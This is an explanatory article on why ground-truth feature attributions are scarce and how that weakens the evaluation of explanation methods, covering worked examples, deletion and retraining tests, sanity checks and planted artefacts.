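# Ground-truth feature attributions: why they are scarce and how this limits the evaluation of explanation methods

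## What a correct feature attribution would be, and why ordinary data do not contain one

A feature attribution method is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input a score, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence or a column in a table. People usually draw the scores for an image as a coloured overlay, or heatmap. Developers use attributions to debug models, and medical researchers use them to check that a diagnostic model bases its answers on sound evidence.

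These uses assume that the scores are right, which is hard to establish. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a neural network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Cancer is much more common in the centre's images, each of which also has a small timestamp in the top-left corner, so a network can do well by relying on the timestamp. Suppose a radiologist computes a heatmap for one positive case and it highlights a patch of lung. The network may be using the lung tissue, or it may be using the timestamp, in which case the heatmap is wrong, and dangerous because it is medically plausible. The radiologist can't check the heatmap because the dataset contains images and diagnoses but no record of which pixels the network used.

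Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the timestamp can compare its predictions with and without the timestamp. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, people use heatmaps to find artefacts they did not anticipate.

### Right about the data or right about the model

The radiologist lacks ground truth, which is an attribution, or at least a set of important features, known independently of the method under test. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of the term in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Ground truth about the data is the set of features statistically related to the label in the process that generated the data. For the X-rays, that set includes both the tumour and the timestamp. Ground truth about the model is the set of features that the trained network's output depends on, whether or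 not it should. That could be the tumour, the timestamp or both.

An attribution method explains a model, so its scores should reflect how the model uses its features. It is much easier to know which features matter in the data, because anyone who generates a synthetic dataset knows what they put in. Much of the work in building a benchmark therefore goes into arguing that a model trained on such data must have learned the intended features and no others.

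Faithfulness and plausibility differ in a similar way. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour, and plausible if it matches what people consider the right reasons. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them learns to rely on the cross, so a faithful heatmap highlights it. A human judge marks this heatmap as bad, unable to tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

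Researchers still measure plausibility and report it as a strength. To evaluate *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, its developers had clinicians review 100 heatmaps of correctly classified images. The clinicians gave the heatmaps a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5 and saw attention to visible artefacts in 9% of them. Such reviews are useful because the 9% may point to a real problem. The mean score is weaker evidence, because a method that tended to highlight the middle of the chest regardless of what the network was doing could score about as well.

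### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest method is the gradient, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of the model's output f with respect to feature i. It measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the derivative by the feature's value.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The baseline, written x′, is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features; for images it could be a black picture. The score of feature i is

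(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input x and the baseline x′. This property is called completeness.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does not need access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by blanking out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

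Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. If features are added one at a time, starting from none, the Shapley value of feature i is the change in the prediction when i is added, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of additive methods, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

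Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the network's output with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The grids often measure only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmaps look like soft blobs.

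Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides the score each neuron has received among the neurons that fed into it, under a conservation rule intended to keep the total constant.

### A fully known function without a unique answer

These methods can disagree even when the model is simple, and a simple model does not necessarily show which one is right. One example is f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

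The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 here, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is also 1. Gradient times input therefore gives (1, 1). Single-feature deletion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value of 0. The output falls from 1 to 0 in both cases, so this method also gives (1, 1).

For Integrated Gradients, the straight line from the baseline to the input runs through the points (α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ at each point is α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is one half. By symmetry, the attribution is (0.5, 0.5). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ first leaves the output at 0, because x₂ is still absent, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is one half, so by symmetry the attribution is again (0.5, 0.5).

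Nobody has hidden anything about this function, and the scores still differ by a factor of two. Each pair is a correct answer to some question. The product collapses without x₁ and equally without x₂, so (1, 1) is right for how much would go missing if one feature vanished. The scores then sum to 2, though, while the output rose by only 1, and (0.5, 0.5) is right for how to divide that 1 between two equal partners. Squaring the second feature splits the methods further, because Integrated Gradients then favours x₂ and the Shapley value does not:

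| Method | f = x₁ × x₂ | f = x₁ × x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Single-feature deletion | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The attribution also depends on the baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline for the plain product, x₂ never changes, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give all the credit to x₁, an attribution of (1, 0). The function alone does not determine which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists several that practitioners choose, including all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

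If the input had a third feature that the function ignored, however, all four methods would give it a score of zero. Most benchmark designers therefore specify only which features matter, rather than exact scores, and check whether those features receive the high scores.

The usual measure is the attribution share, the fraction of the total attribution that falls inside the region known to matter. If sᵢ is the score of feature i and F is the set of features that matter, then

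share(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the features in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all features).

Zhou and colleagues call it Attr%. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call a very similar ratio relevance mass accuracy, as does *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the term attribution localization. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, use a related measure, the energy-based pointing game. The versions differ in details such as how they treat negative scores. Arras and colleagues first merge the three colour channels of each pixel into one positive number. They tried ten ways to do this and reported the best for each method, which favours the methods.

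An attribution share means little without the size of the region. If the region covers 40% of the image, an uninformative heatmap that spreads its scores evenly still gets a share of 0.4. A heatmap with a single bright pixel gets a perfect 1 if that pixel happens to lie inside the region, even if the network used the whole region. For the product above, with an ignored third feature, every method in the table gets a share of 1, so the measure does not detect any of the differences between them.

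### Why ordinary datasets come without an answer key

Computing a share requires knowing the region, and for ordinary data nobody does. Part of the reason is that labels record only the answer. A person who labels an X-ray writes down "cancer", not which pixels a network will use, and could not know those pixels because the network does not exist yet. Classification labels also work for any number of models, whereas ground-truth attributions apply to one trained model and may no longer be correct after somebody retrains it. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) notes that creating such attribution labels is circular, because it would require an accurate interpretation of the model, which is what attribution is supposed to provide. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, draws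 the same conclusion from the phrase "black box", since a model would not be a black box if anyone could read true importance scores out of it.

Some photograph collections include not only labels but also boxes or outlines around the objects, which researchers have often treated as the correct region. Arras and colleagues object that an image classifier need not base its decision on the object. They cite earlier findings that classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and report a herd of sheep in a lush hilly landscape that contains none. A faithful heatmap of that landscape would highlight the grass, and a test based on outlines of sheep would mark it wrong.

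People can guess that a classifier might use grass as a shortcut, but many other shortcuts came as a surprise. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* recounts a finding by DeGrave and colleagues that detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on text markers and on artefacts at the image border. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, adds surgical staples, pen marks and traces of particular scanners. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes face classifiers that consistently judged people in neckties not to be smiling. An annotator asked in advance to outline the pixels relevant to a smile would almost certainly not have included the tie. Annotations that people make from their own understanding of the task therefore leave out unexpected shortcuts,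 which are the cases for which they want attributions.

Even a complete list of the useful features in a dataset would not be enough to determine the correct attributions, because equally accurate models can use different features. Suppose that two yes-or-no features always agree with each other and with the label. A model that copies the first feature, one that copies the second and one that averages them are all right every time. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for the third when both features equal 1. Natural images are full of such redundancy. Zhou and colleagues remark that in the X-ray example a network might ignore the timestamp and work as doctors do, and a heatmap should highlight the timestamp only if the network uses it.

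One could try to find the correct attribution by removing a feature and seeing whether the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write the importance of a component S as f(x) − f(x without S), which is the deletion from the product example applied to a group of features. But a model that takes in a fixed grid of pixels cannot process "x without S", so the removed pixels have to be replaced with something. Painting the timestamp black gives the network an X-ray with a black rectangle in the corner, which may well be unlike anything in its training data. Replacing a retired loan applicant's age with the average age produces a row that describes a 41-year-old with 45 years of employment. If the output then changes, the cause may be the missing feature or the strange replacement. Similarly, when an explanation scores badly in a test, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model's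 erratic response to odd inputs. Akhavan Rahnama calls this kind of uncertainty the blame problem. Deletion tests, which rank methods by what happens when highly scored features are removed, have the same problem.

People also disagree about what "important" means, as the product example showed, and for real models the disagreement is large. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, since each is correct relative to its own assumptions.

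Zhou and colleagues do not go quite that far. They agree that the exact values may be a matter of definition but insist on some minimum requirements. LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, they argue, but both would be plainly bad if they highlighted features that the model completely ignores. This position is sensible and makes benchmarks possible, but it still favors some definitions over others. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. At the input (1, 1), one version of the Shapley value fills in absent features with random draws from the data, and gives (0.5, 0). Another version replaces the output with its expected value given the features still present. Since x₂ reveals x₁, that version gives (0.25, 0.25), crediting a feature that the model does not use. Its defenders can reply that x₂ does carry information about the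 output. There is a related dispute over suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Which features should receive any credit, and not only how much, therefore depends partly on the definition of attribution.

### What researchers do instead

Without ground-truth attributions, researchers have often judged explanations by looking at the heatmaps. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible. About 58% evaluated explanations quantitatively, and 22% ran a study with users, though fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited experts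 in the relevant field. Agreement with background knowledge, or plausibility, was one of the two properties that papers measured most often, while correctness with respect to the model came third.

Newer counts are not directly comparable, but they do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample of 25. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, which makes the 56% hard to interpret, because a paper can claim to test faithfulness without settling what its scores should be faithful to.

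In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure for studies with people, 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read the 253 papers that matched, so they would have missed any study mentioned only in the body of a paper. The 11% and 22% figures are probably better estimates for the main conferences. User studies mostly measure whether people find explanations convincing or useful, and would not have shown the radiologist whether the network was reading the timestamp.

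Practitioners are in a similar position. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, a small group that may lean towards enthusiasts. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of method, at 71%, spread over 16 techniques. To evaluate their explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, while 24% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Another of the survey's findings was that 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, one of the two most common complaints.

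Researchers have tested explanations against a known answer much less often than against expectations. In a table of evaluation techniques drawn from 361 papers, Nauta and colleagues cite about 60 that compared explanations with expectations based on domain knowledge, 18 that built artificial data with a known rule, and 7 that applied an explanation method to a model simple enough to read. Since then, the number of metrics has grown faster than the number of known answers to test against. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that found more than 400 evaluation metrics and no consensus among them, while Stefanowski still finds too few well-prepared datasets with precise annotations of the expected explanation.

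## Ranking methods without known answers: deletion tests and their disagreements

People who use attribution methods tend to run several and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

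Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that predicts a risk label from seven facts about a criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news sentences, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored segments of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages an attribution over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

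In another study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Such conflicts don't prove any method wrong, but users still have to pick one. Without ground truth, researchers who want to advise them fall back on tests that need only the model and some data.

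### Deleting pixels and recording the output

The best-known test is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced along with LRP. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel, or a small block of pixels, with something uninformative such as grey or a random colour.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
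4. Continue down the list for L steps.

The recorded outputs form a deletion curve. If the curve falls quickly, the heatmap has presumably found the pixels that the model needed. Samek and colleagues condensed the curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], for k = 0, …, L,

where s(x) is the model's score for the predicted class and xₖ is the image after k deletions. A higher AOPC is better. Other researchers report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. An insertion curve runs the other way, starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the highest-scored pixels first, so that a quick rise is good. Another variant deletes the lowest-scored pixels first, in which case the output should hold steady.

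All of these tests give the model images unlike those it was trained on, which can have a large effect on its predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out patches that do not contain the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Black patches generally push this model towards "healthy", so on a scan with a tumour, a heatmap that highlights the wrong patches can still produce a steep deletion curve.

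One remedy is to fit a small linear correction to the model's outputs so that predictions on partly blacked-out inputs match those on intact ones. With this correction, LIME and SHAP explanations scored better on one of the usual tests. However, they describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one a hospital would run.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They compute a heatmap for every image in the dataset, erase the top-scored fraction of pixels from each, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has seen erased pixels during training, they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The more accuracy it loses, the better the attribution method is judged to be. Training is partly random,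 so they repeat it five times for each method and each fraction. On artificial data with a known set of informative features, the test worked as intended, with accuracy holding up until the deletions reached those features, at 75% of the input.

Because ROAR retrains the network, it no longer checks heatmaps against the model that somebody wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that it is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the X-ray network relies only on the timestamp, and a heatmap correctly highlights it. ROAR erases the timestamp, the new network learns to use the tumour instead, and accuracy barely drops, so the correct heatmap gets a poor score. A heatmap that covered both the timestamp and the tumour would score better, even though the original network ignored the tumour. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that when features are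 redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

Erasing pixels can also add information, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes. For example, if a heatmap traces the outline of a bird, erasing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps, both in ROAR and in the related test ROAD. This bias matters for any comparison that includes Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are blurry by construction.

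### Three formulas and a reversal

Some tests score a selected set of features instead of a full ranking. DeYoung and colleagues defined two of them for ERASER, a collection of text tasks that also contains rationales marked by people. Let R be the set of features that an explanation names. Then

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted).

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the features it names should support the prediction by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those features should weaken the prediction.

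Both sound like reasonable demands on a faithful explanation, and they can still rank two explanations in opposite orders. Take three yes-or-no features and the score

s = 0.6 (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.4 x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), where s = 1. One explanation names x₁ and another names x₃.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with this feature deleted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
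|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks {x₁} higher because x₁ alone preserves more of the score. Comprehensiveness ranks {x₃} higher because x₂ fully compensates for the removal of x₁, but nothing compensates for the removal of x₃. The two metrics disagree here even without noise, a neural network or unusual input.

A third formula, infidelity, scores the attribution values themselves. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Let φ be the list of attribution scores and I a change that somebody subtracts from the input. The attribution predicts that the output will drop by φ·I, the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

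infidelity(φ) = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Lower infidelity is better, and which method scores best depends largely on which changes go into the average. In the example, single-feature deletion gives the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) and the Shapley value gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the changes switch off one feature at a time, single-feature deletion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley value 0.06. If the changes switch off either x₁ and x₂ together or x₃ alone, the Shapley value has an infidelity of 0 and single-feature deletion 0.18. More generally, Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes.

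*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three formulas can produce opposite rankings. Its example has only four features, and switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the conflict does not require an unusual model.

### What the randomisation checks can rule out

A more modest approach is to look for methods that are certainly bad. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In their first check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They did this for a large photograph classifier, in 17 stages, and for smaller networks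 trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In their second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The heatmaps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp boundaries without using a trained model.

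With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap after several stages of randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible in the heatmap whatever the network does. Someone looking at heatmaps that omit the signs could easily mistake one from a randomised network for a real explanation.

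A heatmap that stays the same when the model changes fails the check and cannot help anybody debug the model, however good it looks. A method that produces such heatmaps may still score well on other metrics. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM had done better than other methods on the usual metrics.

Passing the check is much less informative than failing it. A program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass, because new weights would produce new speckle. Whether a method fails also depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, where only one object determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation now both passed and highlighted the right object. In ordinary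 photographs with one main object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to that object, which makes their heatmaps similar for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.

### How reliable the scores are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the tests themselves. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images to compare four attribution methods, including SHAP and gradient times input, with an edge detector as a control. They scored each with AOPC, deleting either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first, and with the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when only that pixel changes. They replaced deleted pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

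When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the highest-scored pixels first, gradient times input ranked best if they filled the deleted pixels with an average colour, and SHAP ranked best if they used random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input worst. They suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low scores to flat areas such as sky, and painting a flat area in an average colour removes little from the picture. This control, which has no information about the network, thus did well because of how photographs look.

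Fake-CAM is a blunter demonstration of the same point. Poppi and colleagues devised this map in 2021, giving full weight to every pixel except one in the corner. A common score called average drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. Fake-CAM barely changes the image, so the network loses almost no confidence and the score is almost perfect, even though the map barely distinguishes between pixels.

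Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than chance would produce. Researchers commonly treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which had inflated agreement by consistently ranking low. This variation would not be an error if a method really suited pictures of frogs better than pictures of ships, but an average over the test set would still be a poor guide to the next image.

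The disagreement between tests is harder to justify. The correlation between the pixel-by-pixel test and AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of AOPC that differed only in replacement colour had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues used one small network, and they caution that the problems they found can occur but do not always. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) support that caution in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, which evaluated attributions of a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. They found that most of their eight metrics ranked methods consistently across samples, but still concluded that no single metric was enough.

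Measuring accuracy, rather than just consistency, requires an explanation already known to be right. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, obtained one from decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, here on single pixels, so anyone can see which pixels it used. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. They then scored the trees' own explanations with four metrics and averaged the results over 2,000 further images.

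| Metric | Value expected for a perfect explanation | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (random groups of pixels) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC on blocks) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use, but parts of the table support this less strongly than the researchers suggest. Region perturbation is an average drop in output, and its best attainable value depends on the model and the image, so it need not be exactly 1. The answer key also reflects a choice to weight each pixel by how well the tree's split on it sorted the training data, which need not match how much the output changes when the pixel does. An imperfect correlation is therefore unsurprising.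 The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is stronger evidence, because the researchers built the answer key the same way both times. It fits the suspicion that deletions do more harm in textured pictures, where a blank looks out of place.

Other checks have been more favourable. Yeh and colleagues report that infidelity agreed with human judgements in a setting with a known correct explanation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a study by Hedström and colleagues that tested ten metrics against a list of conditions a good metric should meet. Pixel flipping scored best, though not perfectly. However, a proof shows that deletion tests can give a method a higher score for highlighting suppressor variables.

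### Averaging over many tests

Some studies have responded to the many imperfect scores by collecting them. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), condenses the metrics from 362 sources into 41. The LATEC study, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), computed 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 evaluation scores on several kinds of network, and released them so that others could test new metrics on the same heatmaps. In that study, rounding the stored values to 32-bit precision, a standard format, turned some heatmaps into all zeros and made some scores undefined.

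*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a way to combine such results. It treats each combination of dataset, model and test as one case and ranks the methods within each case. The final ranking reflects how often one method beats another across cases.

Averaging guards against a result that holds for only one network or one replacement colour, but not against errors that the cases share. If most tests favour blurry heatmaps, the average will too. Averaging also cannot settle a conflict like the one between {x₁} and {x₃}. Each explanation comes first once, so they tie on average, even though each question has a clear winner.

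### Real models, and the case for choosing by use

Deletion tests have faults, but unlike most tests with known answers, they run on the model and the data that people care about. They also don't require an argument that the network must have learned what its makers intended. Suppose that blanking out the highlighted patch of lung leaves the cancer score at 0.98, but blanking out the timestamp lowers it to 0.1. Anyone defending the heatmap would have to explain these results.

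Tomsett and colleagues also give a practical reason. In early experiments, they generated pictures from simple rules so that they would have ground truth, but they could do this only with very simple models. The results differed from those they got with more complex models and data, so a test with known answers may be accurate for the simple case it covers without being informative about others.

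Shanklin and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that much of the disagreement between the criteria is not error. They rewrite eight of them in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons. All eight test whether an explanation makes a true claim about the model's behaviour. But an explanation like {x₁} could mean either that the prediction depends on x₁ or that x₁ is enough to support it. Faithfulness is therefore an incomplete requirement, and each criterion completes it differently. Evaluators then need to justify their choice of criterion by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

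Their test case is credit, where American law requires a lender that rejects an application to state the principal reasons. Under official guidance, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the rejection notice lists those with the largest shares.

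Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score (the log-odds of default) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in that order, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of those. If that figure was wrong because of a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

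Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also disagree about this notice. If deleted features take their values from the approved profile, the original notice, which cites late payments and inquiries, has a comprehensiveness of 5.5, while one citing late payments and credit use would have 7. The original notice does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 4 against 6.5, so a lender could defend either notice with a respectable metric.

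The law's purpose partly narrows the choice. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short. This supports comparing the applicant with somebody who only just qualified, rather than with the very strong profile that the Wells Fargo researchers used as an illustration. That purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act together, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fit the example above, but it fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the OR in the earlier formula. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

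Their account treats disagreement as a difference in questions, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat it as a failure of measurement. Both kinds occur. The reversal between {x₁} and {x₃} must be a difference in questions, since every number in it is exact. The brain scan is a failure of measurement, because nobody blacks out healthy tissue to learn how a classifier reacts to black squares. Choosing a criterion to suit the use resolves differences in questions but not failures of measurement.

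### What it means to win

Papers that introduce attribution methods still commonly support them with such scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares its new image method, AHA, with eight others. AHA's strongest version has the best deletion score, 0.108 against 0.121 for the strongest rival, TIS, and narrowly the best insertion score, 0.601 against 0.598, but TIS is slightly ahead on average drop. In the same table, MDA beats ViT-CX on both deletion and insertion, but its average drop is more than three times as bad, 59.8 against 17.2. The ranking of these two methods therefore depends on which metrics a paper reports.

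The claim that AHA beats TIS therefore means that, for the model and images tested and one way of removing pixels, the output fell faster on average when AHA chose the order. This shows how the model responds to damaged images, but it is evidence about explanations only if we also know what replaced the removed pixels, whether the methods would rank the same with a different replacement, how much the scores vary between images, and how well an edge detector does on the same test. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can adjust such settings, deliberately or not, until the desired method wins. A gap of 0.003 in insertion, with no indication of how much it would change with another replacement, gives a radiologist no reason to trust one heatmap over the other.

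## Artefacts planted in photographs and reviews

Researchers can create a known answer by adding an artefact, such as a watermark, to some of the training images. They then train a network on the images and check whether its heatmaps highlight the watermark. Making sure that the network relies on the watermark is difficult, because the network could ignore it, just as it could ignore the timestamp in the X-ray example.

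### Spoiling the labels first

Zhou and colleagues get round this by making the original content of the images a poor guide to the labels. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise flip it.
2. Add an artefact that depends on the new label, for example a watermark on every image now labelled positive.

If r = 0.7, even a perfect diagnostician who looks only at the lungs will agree with just 70% of the new labels after the first step. If r = 0.2, the best policy is to give the opposite of the true diagnosis, which matches the new label 80% of the time. Accuracy without the artefact is therefore capped at max(r, 1 − r), and a network that does clearly better must be using the artefact. At r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the original content doesn't help predict them.

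A network could beat the cap by luck on a small test set, but the binomial distribution bounds the probability. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a network that ignores the artefact has less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of getting 95% right.

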